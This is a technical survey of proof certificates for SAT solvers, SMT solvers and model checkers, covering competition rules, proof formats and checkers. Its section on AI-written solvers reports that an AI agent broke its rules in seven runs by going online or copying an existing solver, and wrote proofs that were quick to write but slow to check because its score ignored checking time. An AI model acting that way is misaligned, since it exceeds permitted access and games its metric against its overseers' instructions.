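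The general theorem covers every possible stream, so damaged data can only make the check fail. Szeider tested this by introducing 13 faults, such as changed digits, swapped pieces and a solver killed halfway, and none produced a theorem. The user has to trust Lean's unverified compiler and runtime system, and 171 lines of code that read the stream. In this respect the guarantee is weaker than cake_lpr's, which extends to the machine code.

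The import is also slow by the standards of verified checkers, taking about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa on the 276-megabyte proof. Memory is less of a problem, because the tool can regularly discard the entries of deleted clauses. Doing so reduced peak memory from 23 gigabytes to 3.7 gigabytes for a 491-gigabyte proof.

In the largest test, Szeider solved the hexagon problem again in 312,418 cases and streamed 174 terabytes of proofs into Lean without saving them. All the checks succeeded, but an early version of the tool used the same name for every stream, and the axioms it recorded for different cases contradict one another, so Szeider does not claim the final theorem.

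Later imports avoided this mistake. One of them proves that 312 is the smallest n for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. The solvers ran for 4,045 processor hours and wrote 25.9 terabytes of proofs, and the import took another 1,087 hours. For this theorem, Szeider also proved in Lean that the formula expresses the mathematical statement correctly, so the translation into clauses does not have to be trusted.

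## How proofs became compulsory in SAT solving

Most leading SAT solvers can write proofs largely because the SAT Competition requires them. Researchers have held this competition, or a smaller event in its place, every year since 2002. Developers who want a prize have to follow its rules, and the organisers tightened the rules on proofs in stages:

| Year | Where solvers had to provide proofs | Accepted proofs |
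|---|---|---|
| 2011 | only in a separate track without prizes | several formats |
| 2013 | sequential tracks for unsatisfiable formulas | one resolution format, two clausal formats |
| 2014 | the same tracks | DRAT |
| 2016 | Main track | DRAT |
| 2020 | Main track | DRAT, with a second check by a verified checker |
| 2023 | Main track | a choice of four checkers |
| 2025 and 2026 | Main track | a choice of three verified toolchains |

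A sequential solver uses a single processor core, and the Main track is the competition's central event for such solvers.

### From a side event to a condition for medals

Optional proof tracks took place in 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to *25 years of SAT* (Biere, 2022). Allen Van Gelder, who had named RUP, organised the 2011 track. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) described it as experimental, with no prizes or official ranking. The main track did not require proofs that year, so developers had little to gain from adding them.

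In 2013, the SAT Competition began requiring proofs from sequential solvers competing for medals on unsatisfiable formulas. Under its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2013), a formula counted only if the organisers' checker accepted the proof. A solver whose proof was rejected lost credit for that formula but was not disqualified. Tracks that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas still required no proofs.

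The organisers accepted both resolution and clausal proofs, but every entrant chose a clausal format. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) estimated that a solver typically needed only ten more lines of code to write clausal proofs. It described the change needed for resolution proofs as hard and warned that such proofs might not fit into the 100 gigabytes of disk space. The organisers also provided a patch that added clausal proofs to MiniSat (SAT Competition, *Description of the Tracks*, 2013). Many developers started from MiniSat's code and could use the patch unchanged. The patch was probably also the source of the unintended deletions that made most proofs from 2018 invalid by the written definition of DRAT.

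In 2014 the organisers dropped every format except DRAT. Solvers that already wrote clausal proofs with deletions needed no change, because those proofs are also valid DRAT. A few runs that year produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, and the organisers later allowed a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space. They never brought resolution proofs back because, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), no recent participant had shown interest in a format that was so complicated to produce and took so much space to store.

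The scoring also favours clausal proofs. The organisers rank solvers by solving time and do not count checking time, so a developer loses nothing by writing a proof that is quick to produce and slow to check, provided the check finishes within its own limit. In 2020 and 2025 that limit was 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's limit. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, reported that checking took roughly as long as solving, and asked whether the competition should have a track that adds the two times. Such a track would reward developers for writing hints, which take the solver a little time to produce but save the checker much more.

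### When the rule reached the Main track

Sources disagree on when the Main track began to require proofs. Biere gives 2013, but that year's rule covered only the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. The SAT Race's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2019) made DRAT proofs compulsory. In 2020 the organisers wrote, "This year we will require certificates", which sounds like a new rule, but they used the same sentence on the SAT Competition's page for 2022.

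Judging by the rules, proofs became compulsory in the SAT Competition's Main track in 2016, when the organisers abolished the separate tracks for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. According to *SAT Competition 2016* (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017), an unsatisfiable formula in the Main track counted as solved only if DRAT-trim accepted the solver's proof. In the other tracks, the solver only had to claim that the formula was unsatisfiable.

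By 2020 the organisers were checking proofs twice, first with DRAT-trim and then with the verified checker cake_lpr. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) report in *SAT Competition 2020* that cake_lpr rejected none of the proofs that DRAT-trim had accepted. However, cake_lpr sometimes ran out of time or memory, and the organisers then relied on DRAT-trim alone. Of the 64 solvers submitted, counting configurations separately, four were disqualified from the Main track for invalid proofs. Six others were disqualified for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula.

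For the 2023 SAT Competition, the organisers invited outside proposals for proof formats. In their *Call for Verified Proof Checkers*, they asked for formats with a formally verified checker and required the checker to run in time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and proof. Programs that only prepare a proof for the checker, for instance by adding hints, could remain unverified. *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) lists four checkers that developers could choose from. By 2025 the options were cake_lpr, GRAT, and VeriPB with its verified checker CakePB.

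The penalty for an incorrect proof has also increased. Under the SAT Competition's 2026 *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single incorrect proof disqualifies the solver.

### Techniques that solvers could not log

Compulsory proofs disadvantage a solver that uses a technique the accepted formats cannot express, or one its developers have not yet learned to log. This happened to BreakIDCOMiniSatPS in the first year of the Main track rule. It combined a SAT solver with a symmetry-breaking program and could not write proofs, so it entered only the No-Limits track, which did not require them. It won that track with 178 of 350 formulas solved, ahead of Lingeling in second place with 162. In the Main track, Lingeling came third, only two formulas behind the winner, so symmetry breaking might well have decided the result there. The comparison is rough because the No-Limits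 track used only new formulas.

DRAT has no known general method for handling programs that break several symmetries, so Balyo and colleagues were too optimistic when they remarked that it can express symmetry-breaking techniques.

The organisers first responded with the No-Limits track, which gave such solvers a place to compete. In 2020 its top solvers were the same as the Main track's, so the proof rule did not keep a better entrant from winning that year. This is only limited evidence that the rule does no harm, because developers may never build a solver they expect the rules to exclude.

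Richer proof formats were a better answer. Once VeriPB was available in 2023, BreakID could return to the Main track together with the solver Kissat. A year later, this combination ranked second on satisfiable formulas (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). In 2026, satsuma-iter+kissat, which also breaks symmetries, won the Main track with 276 formulas solved, according to SAtRes. The objection was correct in 2016, and researchers needed about a decade to resolve it for symmetry breaking.

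The 2026 competition had an Experimental track for techniques that still lack proofs. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* set a higher standard for a prize there, requiring a solver to outperform "any of the top three solvers" of the Main track.

The Parallel and Cloud tracks, for solvers that use many processor cores, did not require proofs of unsatisfiability in 2026 either. Only the Main track did, though solvers in every track had to print a satisfying assignment if they found one. Froleyks and colleagues explained in their article on the 2020 competition that proofs would be just as desirable for parallel solvers, but that nobody had a good way to produce them efficiently. Three of the 14 parallel configurations gave wrong answers that year, as did two of the six solvers in a track for incremental solving.

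Parallel solvers now have ways to check their answers, including Mallob's real-time checking and the PalRUP format. In 2024 a version of Mallob with real-time checking came third in the Parallel track, solving 345 formulas to the winner's 353, although the rules did not require checking. Mallob's checked version did much worse in 2026, which suggests why organisers might hesitate to make checking compulsory.

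### Demand from mathematics and industry

Some users needed proofs before the competition required them. Biere dates the demand for proofs in model checking to 2003. Model checkers that extract interpolants or unsatisfiable cores need a proof even if their users fully trust the solver.

Mathematicians need proofs for a different reason. A claim that no colouring or sequence of some kind exists is not a theorem without a proof. Early SAT results from 2003 on van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, had no certificates.

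A famous conjecture by Paul Erdős concerns infinite sequences in which every term is +1 or −1. It says that for every such sequence and every limit, there is a step length d for which the sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on eventually exceeds the limit in absolute value. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa produced a certified proof for the limit 2. They found a sequence of 1,160 terms in which no such sum exceeds 2 in absolute value, and a SAT solver showed that no sequence of 1,161 terms has this property. The proof took up about 13 gigabytes, far more than a referee could read.

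Later proofs were much larger. The 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples took up 200 terabytes, and Biere puts Heule's proof about the fifth Schur number at 4,000 terabytes. The competition had already made proofs compulsory for unsatisfiable formulas in 2013, so these results cannot have caused that rule. The rule probably contributed to the results by ensuring that mathematicians had fast solvers that could write proofs.

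Biere gives railway interlocking as his industrial example of mandatory certification, but he does not name the regulations or say how many companies they affect. His example is evidence that some engineers must have proofs, but not that the practice is common.

The competition had its own reason to require proofs: a solver that wrongly skips part of the search can finish sooner, and without a proof it may earn points for this. Biere lists preventing such unsound shortcuts among the uses of proofs. The same protection now lets people use solvers whose code nobody has read.

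### Solvers written by an AI agent

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), Green, Le Goues and Brown at Carnegie Mellon University had an AI agent write hundreds of SAT solvers, each for a single kind of formula. They started from a public collection of 31,809 formulas in 189 families. Formulas in a family share an origin, such as one puzzle or one verification tool.

For each family, the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex) saw 80% of the formulas and had to write a solver from scratch. It had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions for testing. The researchers kept the other 20% hidden to evaluate the result. They ran the agent three times per family, once each for DRAT, PR and VeriPB proofs. A run cost $37 on average, so producing three solvers for a family and choosing the best cost roughly $110.

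The agent often worked out what problem the formulas described and solved that problem directly. For example, one family describes rooks on a chessboard, and its solver shows that a formula is unsatisfiable by counting rooks and rows. About 61% of the solvers contained such a direct method, and 58% used clause learning, often alongside other methods.

The researchers compared the best specialised solver for each family with a strong opponent, chosen separately for each family from the overall winners of the last four competitions. Solvers had ten minutes per formula, and an unsolved formula counted as twenty minutes:

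| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up (geometric mean) | 12.0 times | 5.03 times |
| Families in which the specialised solver was faster | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Families in which it was at least 100 times faster | 27% | 14% |

When checking time was counted, nine families gained an advantage and nine others lost theirs, so the number of faster families is the same in both columns by coincidence. In one of the families that lost its advantage, the specialised solver went from 917 times faster to almost four times slower, because the agent had found a proof that was quick to write but slow to check. The agent was instructed to keep checking fast as well, but its score left out checking time.

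The average also includes some poor results. On a family of 2,597 formulas about circuits, the best of the three solvers solved 341 of the 520 hidden formulas, while the general-purpose solver solved 499. A specialised solver also has to save at least as much time as it takes to write. In the researchers' simulations, writing one was the best strategy for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.

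Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototypes into a general-purpose solver, which they say "won the SAT track" at the 2026 SAT Competition. This most likely refers to the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since the competition ranks solvers separately on satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas and both. They credit the overall victory in the Main track to satsuma-iter+kissat. AI-generated solvers, which could not win the regular prizes, had their own sub-tracks, and the paper does not specify whether the solver won in one of these. The certificate for a satisfiable formula is the assignment, so a win on satisfiable formulas does not test the solver's proofs.

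The experiment on the 189 families is better evidence for the value of proofs. The agent wrote nearly 500,000 lines of code for the selected solvers, and no human could have reviewed all of it at this price. Each solver also relies on assumptions about how its family's formulas are built, and an assumption that holds for every formula the agent saw may be false for the next one. Certificates spare the user from having to trust these assumptions. If the checker is correct, a false assumption can waste her time but cannot give her a wrong answer.

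The researchers tested this by running the solvers on formula families the agent had not written them for. Most solvers detected that the formulas were unfamiliar and gave up at once. The checkers rejected answers in only seven combinations of solver and family. Six were false alarms caused by a bug in dpr-trim, the unverified program that prepares PR proofs for cake_lpr. The seventh was a real error. The solver read the formula in 64-kilobyte blocks and lost any minus sign that fell at the end of a block, which turned "not x" into "x". Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because it could happen only in a clause longer than 64 kilobytes.

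Certificates do not show that an agent has followed its instructions. In seven of the 567 runs, the agent broke the rules by going online or by including an existing solver in its code. An answer obtained this way can still be correct and pass every check, so the researchers had to search the agent's records and code to find these cases. They then repeated the runs.

They also put specialised solvers into five existing systems and tried them on new tasks. A number above 1 means that the system ran faster than with its usual solver or method:

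| System | Task | Cases compared | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | comparing circuits | 8 of 16 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| ORFS | comparing circuits | 32 of 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| CBMC | verifying C programs | 13 of 15 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Kani | verifying Rust programs | 3 of 7 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conda | choosing software packages | 2 of 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

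Only the two circuit tasks still ran faster once the answers were checked, and in OpenTitan the specialised solver could not handle half of the cases. The times differ partly because the usual tools do less work. None of the five checks proofs by default, and Green and colleagues note that real systems often rely on their solver's answers and run it with proof-writing switched off. CBMC and Kani also save time by keeping one solver running through a series of related queries, which the specialised solvers do not support. Conda's default solver, libmamba, is a custom program that works at a higher level than SAT formulas. On the one new task that allowed a comparison with Conda's older SAT solver, the specialised solver was 1.20 times as fast without checking and 0.89 times as fast with it.

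## Proofs from SMT solvers

Most SMT solvers contain a SAT solver, and clausal proofs cover that part well. But the SAT solver treats "x < 0" as a Boolean variable, so other parts of the SMT solver reason about numbers, strings and arrays. Their steps are harder to certify. SMT solvers have produced proofs for more than twenty years, yet no format has become standard and few users check the proofs.

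### Combining a SAT solver with theory solvers

A problem with three statements shows how the parts work together:

a = b, p(a), not p(b)

Here a and b are any two objects and p is any property. The problem is unsatisfiable because equal objects have the same properties.

The SMT solver first replaces each atom (a basic statement such as a = b) with a Boolean variable. The SAT solver treats the variables for a = b, p(a) and p(b) as unrelated, so it makes the first two true and the third false. It passes this assignment to the theory solvers, each of which handles one kind of data.

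The theory solver for equality keeps terms that must be equal in the same group. It puts a and b together, so p(a) and p(b) must also have the same value, a step called congruence. The assignment gives them different values, so the theory solver rejects it and returns a clause:

(not a = b or not p(a) or p(b))

This clause is a theory lemma, which means that it is true whatever a, b and p stand for. The SAT solver adds it to the other clauses and can now finish the proof:

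| Number | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a = b) | given |
| 2 | (p(a)) | given |
| 3 | (not p(b)) | given |
| 4 | (not a = b or not p(a) or p(b)) | congruence |
| 5 | empty clause | propagation in clauses 1 to 4 |

On larger problems the exchange continues until the theory solvers accept an assignment or the SAT solver derives the empty clause.

Line 5 is an ordinary RUP step, but line 4 doesn't follow from the other clauses by Boolean reasoning. In *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver*, Barbosa, Reynolds and colleagues give the rules that the solver cvc5 uses for lemmas like line 4. The congruence rule derives p(a) = p(b) from a = b. A second rule derives p(b) from this equality and p(a). A third turns the assumptions a = b and p(a) into conditions, giving "if a = b and p(a), then p(b)", which is line 4 in another form.

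Other theories need different proof rules. For example, the proof of a lemma about linear inequalities includes multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious contradiction, much as in the earlier example with linear equations.

### Quantifiers and preprocessing

Many problems contain statements that begin with "for all", and the solver has to choose which instances of them to use. A complete proof has to justify these instances as well as the clause reasoning and theory lemmas. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that goes through a list and maintains an upper bound on the numbers so far. To show that the bound still holds after the program processes the next number, the solver supposes that some position j violates it. It then applies the statement "for all earlier positions, the number is at most the bound" to j.

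Instances are easy to check, even though useful ones are difficult to find. If a statement holds for all x, it holds for any term of the right type, so the check doesn't depend on why the solver chose that term.

The solver also simplifies the problem before and during the search. For example, if the input contains x = t and x doesn't occur in t, the solver may replace x with t everywhere and drop the equation. It then converts the result into clauses. The SAT solver receives only these clauses, so its proof covers the original problem only if the SMT solver also justifies every simplification and the conversion. In 2023, cvc5's preprocessor had 34 passes, each of which needed its own proof-writing code.

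### From proof-carrying code to proof assistants

Researchers at Stanford developed CVC, one of the first SMT solvers to produce proofs, in the early 2000s. They were motivated partly by proof-carrying code, because a solver could save code suppliers from writing safety proofs by hand.

Proof assistants soon provided another reason for SMT solvers to produce proofs. Users of proof assistants spend much of their time proving small, tedious facts that an SMT solver could settle at once, but they don't want to trust the solver. The proof assistant can instead replay the solver's proof by deriving each step again with its own rules. Z3 began producing proofs in 2008, and by 2010 Sascha Böhme and Tjark Weber could replay them in the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL4. They found this difficult because many of Z3's steps were coarse, and a single one could stand for a long chain of reasoning.

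The solver veriT offered more detailed proofs. Researchers connecting it to the proof assistant Isabelle found that they needed a written specification of veriT's proof format, which later became Alethe. For Coq, another proof assistant, researchers built SMTCoq, a proof checker that they proved correct inside Coq.

LFSC is a proof format and checker that CVC's successors used. The checker reads the proof rules from a file, so developers don't have to write a new checker for each solver's rules or whenever those rules change.

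Some developers never aimed mainly at outside checking. SMTInterpol and MathSAT5 produce proofs so that they can extract unsatisfiable cores and interpolants from them.

### The price of switching proofs on

Tinelli's *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* names speed and coverage as the main historical problems. If developers didn't know how to justify a technique, they could switch it off whenever the user asked for a proof, which slowed the solver. Or they could leave it on and have the solver record a single coarse step, such as "this formula simplifies to that one", which left most of the work to the checker.

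CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, produced no proofs for strings, quantifiers, rewriting or preprocessing. It also had to switch off a simplification that finds facts that hold throughout the problem, such as x = 5, and substitutes them everywhere.

Speed is still a problem for some solvers. Shah and colleagues tested solvers on queries from three program verifiers, tools that translate claims about a program into SMT problems. Their own solver, Sundance, was one of them. Each solver had 60 seconds per query, and the table shows the percentage of queries it solved:

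| Source of queries | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | cvc5 with proofs | Sundance with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (4,086 held-out queries) | 99.8 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Dafny (11,674) | 98.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| F* (3,195) | 97.8 | 97.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

With proof production enabled, Z3 solves almost as many of the F* queries as before, but it no longer solves nearly a third of the Dafny queries. The comparison favours Z3 without proofs, because the queries come from projects that developers had already verified that way and would have rewritten if Z3 had failed. This bias probably exaggerates the effect of producing proofs somewhat, but it can hardly explain a gap of 31 percentage points.

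### How cvc5 builds its proofs

Barbosa and colleagues designed cvc5's proof system to provide both speed and coverage. Each component stores proofs of its own steps. For instance, the preprocessor stores a proof that each simplified formula follows from the input, and a theory solver stores a proof of each lemma. When the SAT solver reaches the empty clause, cvc5 connects these proofs into one that starts from the original problem.

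Most lemmas that a solver finds contribute nothing to the final contradiction, so writing out detailed proofs for all of them would waste time. Where possible, cvc5 stores only enough information to prove a step later, and builds the detailed proof only if the final proof uses that step. It builds a proof immediately if doing so takes little computation, as it does for congruence, or if the information would be hard to recover later.

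cvc5 also has an internal checker for debugging. Each proof rule has a small procedure that computes the conclusion from the premises, or fails if the rule doesn't apply. Developers can run these procedures as soon as the solver creates a step, so they see an error where it arises instead of searching for it in a finished proof.

In 2022 the researchers tested the system on 162,060 unsatisfiable problems from SMT-LIB, the standard collection of SMT problems, with five minutes per problem. Producing proofs roughly doubled the total running time, though the overhead was smaller on most problems, and cvc5 solved almost as many problems as it did without proofs. Of the 145,683 proofs it produced in full detail, 83% contained no trusted steps, which the user has to accept without a detailed justification. The share was 92% for problems with bit-vectors and 80% for the rest.

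These figures leave out some of the overhead, because the baseline already had several techniques switched off that didn't work with proofs. Switching them off made little difference for most problems, but it made cvc5 much slower on bit-vectors, which it could no longer pass to a fast external SAT solver.

Coverage has improved since then. At the 2025 seminar that Bjørner and colleagues organised, Andrew Reynolds reported that all mainstream features of cvc5 now produce complete proofs that an external checker can verify. He also presented a "safe mode", which restricts cvc5 to features that have complete proofs and no known bugs. This mode has full coverage partly because it excludes features without complete proofs, but Reynolds said that it supports all the theories that cvc5's industrial users currently need.

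### Certifying rewrite rules

Rewriting causes much of the difficulty because solvers use hundreds of small rules and developers keep changing them. An example from Barbosa and colleagues shows what a detailed proof involves. The solver wants to replace this inequality with "false":

f(b) + f(a) < f(a − 0) + f(b)

The proof needs the following steps:

1. f(b) + f(a) equals f(a) + f(b), because the order of addition doesn't matter.
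2. a − 0 equals a, so by congruence f(a − 0) + f(b) equals f(a) + f(b).
3. By congruence again, the whole inequality is equivalent to f(a) + f(b) < f(a) + f(b).
4. No number is less than itself, so the inequality is false.

During the search, cvc5 records all this as one coarse step. If the final proof uses that step, cvc5 reruns the rewriter after the search and records each rule it applies.

Someone still has to show that the rules are correct. The developers of cvc5 write many of them in RARE, a small language for rewrite rules. IsaRARE translates each of these rules into an Isabelle lemma. Someone has to prove the lemma only once, and Isabelle can then check a rewrite step by matching it against the lemma.

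Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, compared this method with Isabelle's general-purpose simplification on 9,468 rewrite steps. In their table, general-purpose simplification handled 99.2% of the steps, compared with 98.3% for the lemmas, and was faster in six of the seven sets of problems. Despite these results, they conclude that the lemmas are faster and more robust. The stronger argument for the lemmas is that developers can support a new rule without writing new code in Isabelle.

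Some rewrites are too general for a single lemma, such as the claim that two long polynomials are equal. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) checks such equalities with a program in the proof assistant Lean that multiplies out both polynomials and compares the results. Proving the program correct took about 70 theorems and 620 lines of code, after which Lean can run it on any such step.

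### Nonlinear real arithmetic

Problems that multiply real variables with one another are still very hard to certify, although some of the reasoning is simple. One method replaces a product xy with linear bounds, using facts such as this one, where a and b are constants:

xy ≤ bx + ay − ab exactly if x ≤ a and y ≥ b, or x ≥ a and y ≤ b

Moving all terms to the left turns the inequality into (x − a)(y − b) ≤ 0, and a product is at most zero exactly when its factors have opposite signs or one of them is zero. This fact is straightforward to prove in Lean.

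The difficulty comes from methods that divide the space of possible values into finitely many regions and rule out each one. Their proofs must show that the regions cover the whole space. The boundaries are the zeros of polynomials, so a checker would need much of the same advanced algebra as the solver and may not be much simpler. In the 2022 evaluation, every cvc5 proof that used its version of this method contained trusted steps. In 2025 Erika Ábrahám, who develops such methods, told the same seminar that a solution to the certification problem seemed "completely out of reach".

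### Competing formats and their checkers

Several formats are now in use, and they differ in how they justify theory lemmas:

| Format | Main solvers | Checkers | How it justifies theory lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alethe | veriT, cvc5 | Carcara, Isabelle | 103 fixed rules, some of them coarse |
| CPC | cvc5 | Ethos, Logos, Lean-SMT | more than 660 detailed rules |
| SMTInterpol's format | SMTInterpol | SMTInterpol's own checker | resolution and a small set of axioms |
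| eDRAT | Sundance | Valido | other SMT solvers check each lemma |

Alethe covers quantifiers, linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions, but not bit-vectors or strings. Lachnitt and colleagues count two of its rules as holes. One marks a step that no other rule covers. The other accepts any valid disjunction of linear inequalities over the integers without a hint as to why it is valid, so checking it can be as hard as solving the original problem. Carcara, an unverified checker written in Rust, can use detailed proofs from cvc5 to fill most holes of the second kind in veriT's proofs.

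CPC, the Cooperating Proof Calculus, follows cvc5's internal reasoning and covers far more theories. Its developers define the rules in Eunoia, a language based on the planned version 3 of SMT-LIB. The checker Ethos reads these definitions along with the proof, so, like LFSC, it can work with another solver's rules. According to Reynolds, the user has to trust about 10,000 lines of C++ in Ethos and about 6,500 lines of Eunoia for the rules. Eunoia can also call an external checker for parts of a proof that are in another format, such as a SAT solver's proof.

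eDRAT extends DRAT with theory lemmas. In Sundance, every lemma and quantifier instance reaches the SAT solver as a clause anyway, so the solver only has to record these clauses. The proof adds almost nothing to the running time, and Sundance itself has only 13,612 lines of Rust. Valido, the checking toolchain, can send each theory lemma to another SMT solver. In the experiments it confirmed all of Sundance's proofs except one, on which it ran out of time.

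This is a weaker guarantee than a detailed proof gives, because the other SMT solver becomes part of the trusted base. However, it only has to solve small problems, which are less likely to trigger its bugs. eDRAT also can't express preprocessing and simplification. Sundance does little of either, but a general-purpose solver depends on them heavily. Joseph Reeves and colleagues have developed methods that remove unnecessary lemmas from such a proof before they are checked. They also add proofs for the preprocessing.

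Z3 has gained another detailed format too, which *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) pairs with a verified checker.

### Replaying proofs in Isabelle and Lean

A proof assistant can check an SMT proof without adding the checker to the trusted base. SMTCoq runs a verified checker on the whole proof, which works well because Coq evaluates programs quickly, but SMTCoq's developers have to prove the checker correct again whenever the proof format changes. Mohamed and colleagues chose replay for Lean, which translates each proof step into a Lean proof, because Lean evaluates programs more slowly and cvc5's rules were still changing. If a rule changes, they only have to adapt the code that translates it.

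Lean-SMT translates about 200 of CPC's rules, or roughly 30%. This is enough for the most common kinds of goals in Lean, and the tool leaves any step it can't translate for the user to prove. It is slower than unverified checkers, but generally by less than a factor of ten.

Replay also guards against steps that are valid in SMT-LIB's logic but not in Lean's. SMT-LIB assumes that every type contains at least one object, whereas Lean allows empty types. An SMT solver may therefore derive "some x has property p" from "every x has property p", but in Lean this conclusion is false if the type of x is empty. Lean-SMT rejects such a step unless Lean can establish that the type isn't empty.

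Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to write Alethe proofs and tested them in Isabelle. In the set with the most background facts per problem, Isabelle accepted 2,906 of cvc5's 2,924 proofs and 2,560 of veriT's 2,607. On problems that both solvers solved, replaying a cvc5 proof took 1.3 seconds on average, a little less than cvc5 needed to solve such a problem. Replaying a veriT proof took 0.3 seconds, probably because the researchers who connected veriT to Isabelle had tuned the two systems together.

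This tuning matters when users want an answer within seconds. Isabelle called its SMT tool 267 times while working through its standard library, with a limit of ten seconds per call, including replay. Of these calls, 257 succeeded with veriT, 243 with cvc5 and 119 with Z3.

### Why no single format won

SAT solvers all work on clauses and learn them in much the same way, so one simple test can check nearly all their reasoning steps. SMT solvers support different theories, use different procedures for them and simplify formulas differently, so a proof format that suits one solver can be awkward for another.

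The attempt to make cvc5 write Alethe is a good test of how far solvers can share a proof format, because Alethe had a specification and an independent checker. Translation added almost no running time, but it lengthened the average proof in the largest set from 110 lines to 270. For instance, cvc5 has a rule that concludes B from A and "A implies B", but Alethe doesn't, so cvc5 has to turn the implication into a clause and then apply resolution. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number would have taken so many steps that the researchers added new rules to Alethe.

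They also found that parts of the specification were ambiguous, and that Isabelle lacked some of the rules and in places accepted only the form of proof that veriT produced. Nobody had noticed these problems because no other solver had used the format. Most SMT developers therefore have little reason to adopt another group's format, because doing so takes a lot of work and the format may still not cover everything their solver does.

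The SAT Competition could make proofs compulsory because clausal proofs were easy to add. An equivalent rule for SMT solvers would exclude entrants that can't write proofs, as well as techniques that nobody can yet certify.

### A competition without proofs

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, tried an exhibition track for proofs in 2022. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, list five tracks, none of which is for proofs:

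- single problems
- sequences of related problems
- unsatisfiable cores
- models, meaning satisfying assignments
- parallel solvers

The rules give no reason for the absence of proofs. The most likely reason is the lack of a common format. Another may be computing time, which checking proofs would increase. The 2025 competition took almost ten years of processor time, and the organisers reduced the number of problems for 2026 so that they could finish and check the results in time.

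In the track for models, a program checks satisfying assignments, but the organisers judge "unsatisfiable" answers by comparing them with known answers and with other solvers' answers. If the correct answer to a problem is known, a solver that contradicts it has made an error. If the answer is unknown and two solvers disagree, the organisers remove the problem from the scoring, provided that both solvers were right on all the problems with known answers. If no solver disagrees, the answer counts as correct. A solver can therefore earn a point for a wrong "unsatisfiable" on a problem that no other solver can finish, and it may lose no points even when another solver does finish and contradicts it.

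The organisers check an unsatisfiable core by running other solvers on it, using only those that made no errors in that category. They accept the core if more of these solvers return "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". A proof would make this vote unnecessary, since a checker could confirm the core directly.

In the overall ranking, the penalty for a known error in a category is twice what a solver could gain by solving every problem in that category. Winterer and colleagues calculate that a solver that solves everything is still worth entering if its chance of a soundness bug is below about one in three. They chose this penalty to avoid discouraging new ideas.

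### Demand from auditors

Much of the demand for SMT proofs has come from industry rather than from a competition. Amazon Web Services has helped fund cvc5's proof system and uses it for compliance audits. In spring 2021, the company had to show that it met the payment card industry's security standard, which includes rules on network access. Auditors usually examine a sample of cases by hand. The company instead used solvers to check all cases, and its auditor agreed to accept the output of solvers that produce auditable proofs.

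The time needed to collect and audit this evidence fell by a factor of 10.8. Automation, not the proofs, produced this saving, but the proofs gave the auditor a reason to accept a solver's answer. Amazon needs more than Alethe offers because the access policies it checks contain conditions on strings, such as "the file name begins with bucket/private/". cvc5 was the first SMT solver to produce proofs for its full theory of strings.

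Shah and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, report that program verifiers do not check solvers' proofs. A developer may run a verifier after every small change and wait for the answer, so even a modest delay from proof checking is more noticeable than in an annual audit.

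## Certificates from model checkers

A model checker has to show that a system never reaches a bad state, however long it runs. One SAT proof is usually not enough. To search for a bad state within 100 steps, the model checker can write a formula with 101 copies of the system's variables, one for each moment. The formula requires that the first copy is a starting state, that each copy follows from the one before, and that at least one copy is bad. If a SAT solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, its proof covers every run of up to 100 steps, but the system could still reach a bad state at step 101. A circuit with n bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, so a long enough formula would show whether any bad state is reachable, but with 50 bits it could need about a quadrillion copies.

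### Inductive invariants

The usual way to cover runs of every length is induction. An inductive invariant is a condition on a system's states that passes three checks:

- It holds in every starting state.
- If it holds in a state, it still holds after any single step.
- No bad state satisfies it.

The first two checks establish that the condition holds throughout every run, and the third then establishes that no run reaches a bad state. Each check involves at most two consecutive states, so a checker can express it as one SAT formula of moderate size.

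Suppose a circuit has two bits of memory, a and b, which both start at 0 and swap values at each step. A state is bad if a is 1. The circuit never reaches a bad state, but the condition "a is 0" is not inductive. The state with a = 0 and b = 1 satisfies it, and one step later a is 1. The circuit never reaches that state either, but the second check covers every state that satisfies the condition.

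The stronger condition "a and b are 0" passes all three checks. It holds at the start, swapping two zeros gives two zeros, and it excludes every state in which a is 1. Finding such a condition is the hard part of model checking, and for a processor the condition may involve thousands of bits.

### When a plain invariant is not enough

Some model checkers prove a property without finding an inductive invariant for the circuit. A common method, k-induction, shows that the property holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

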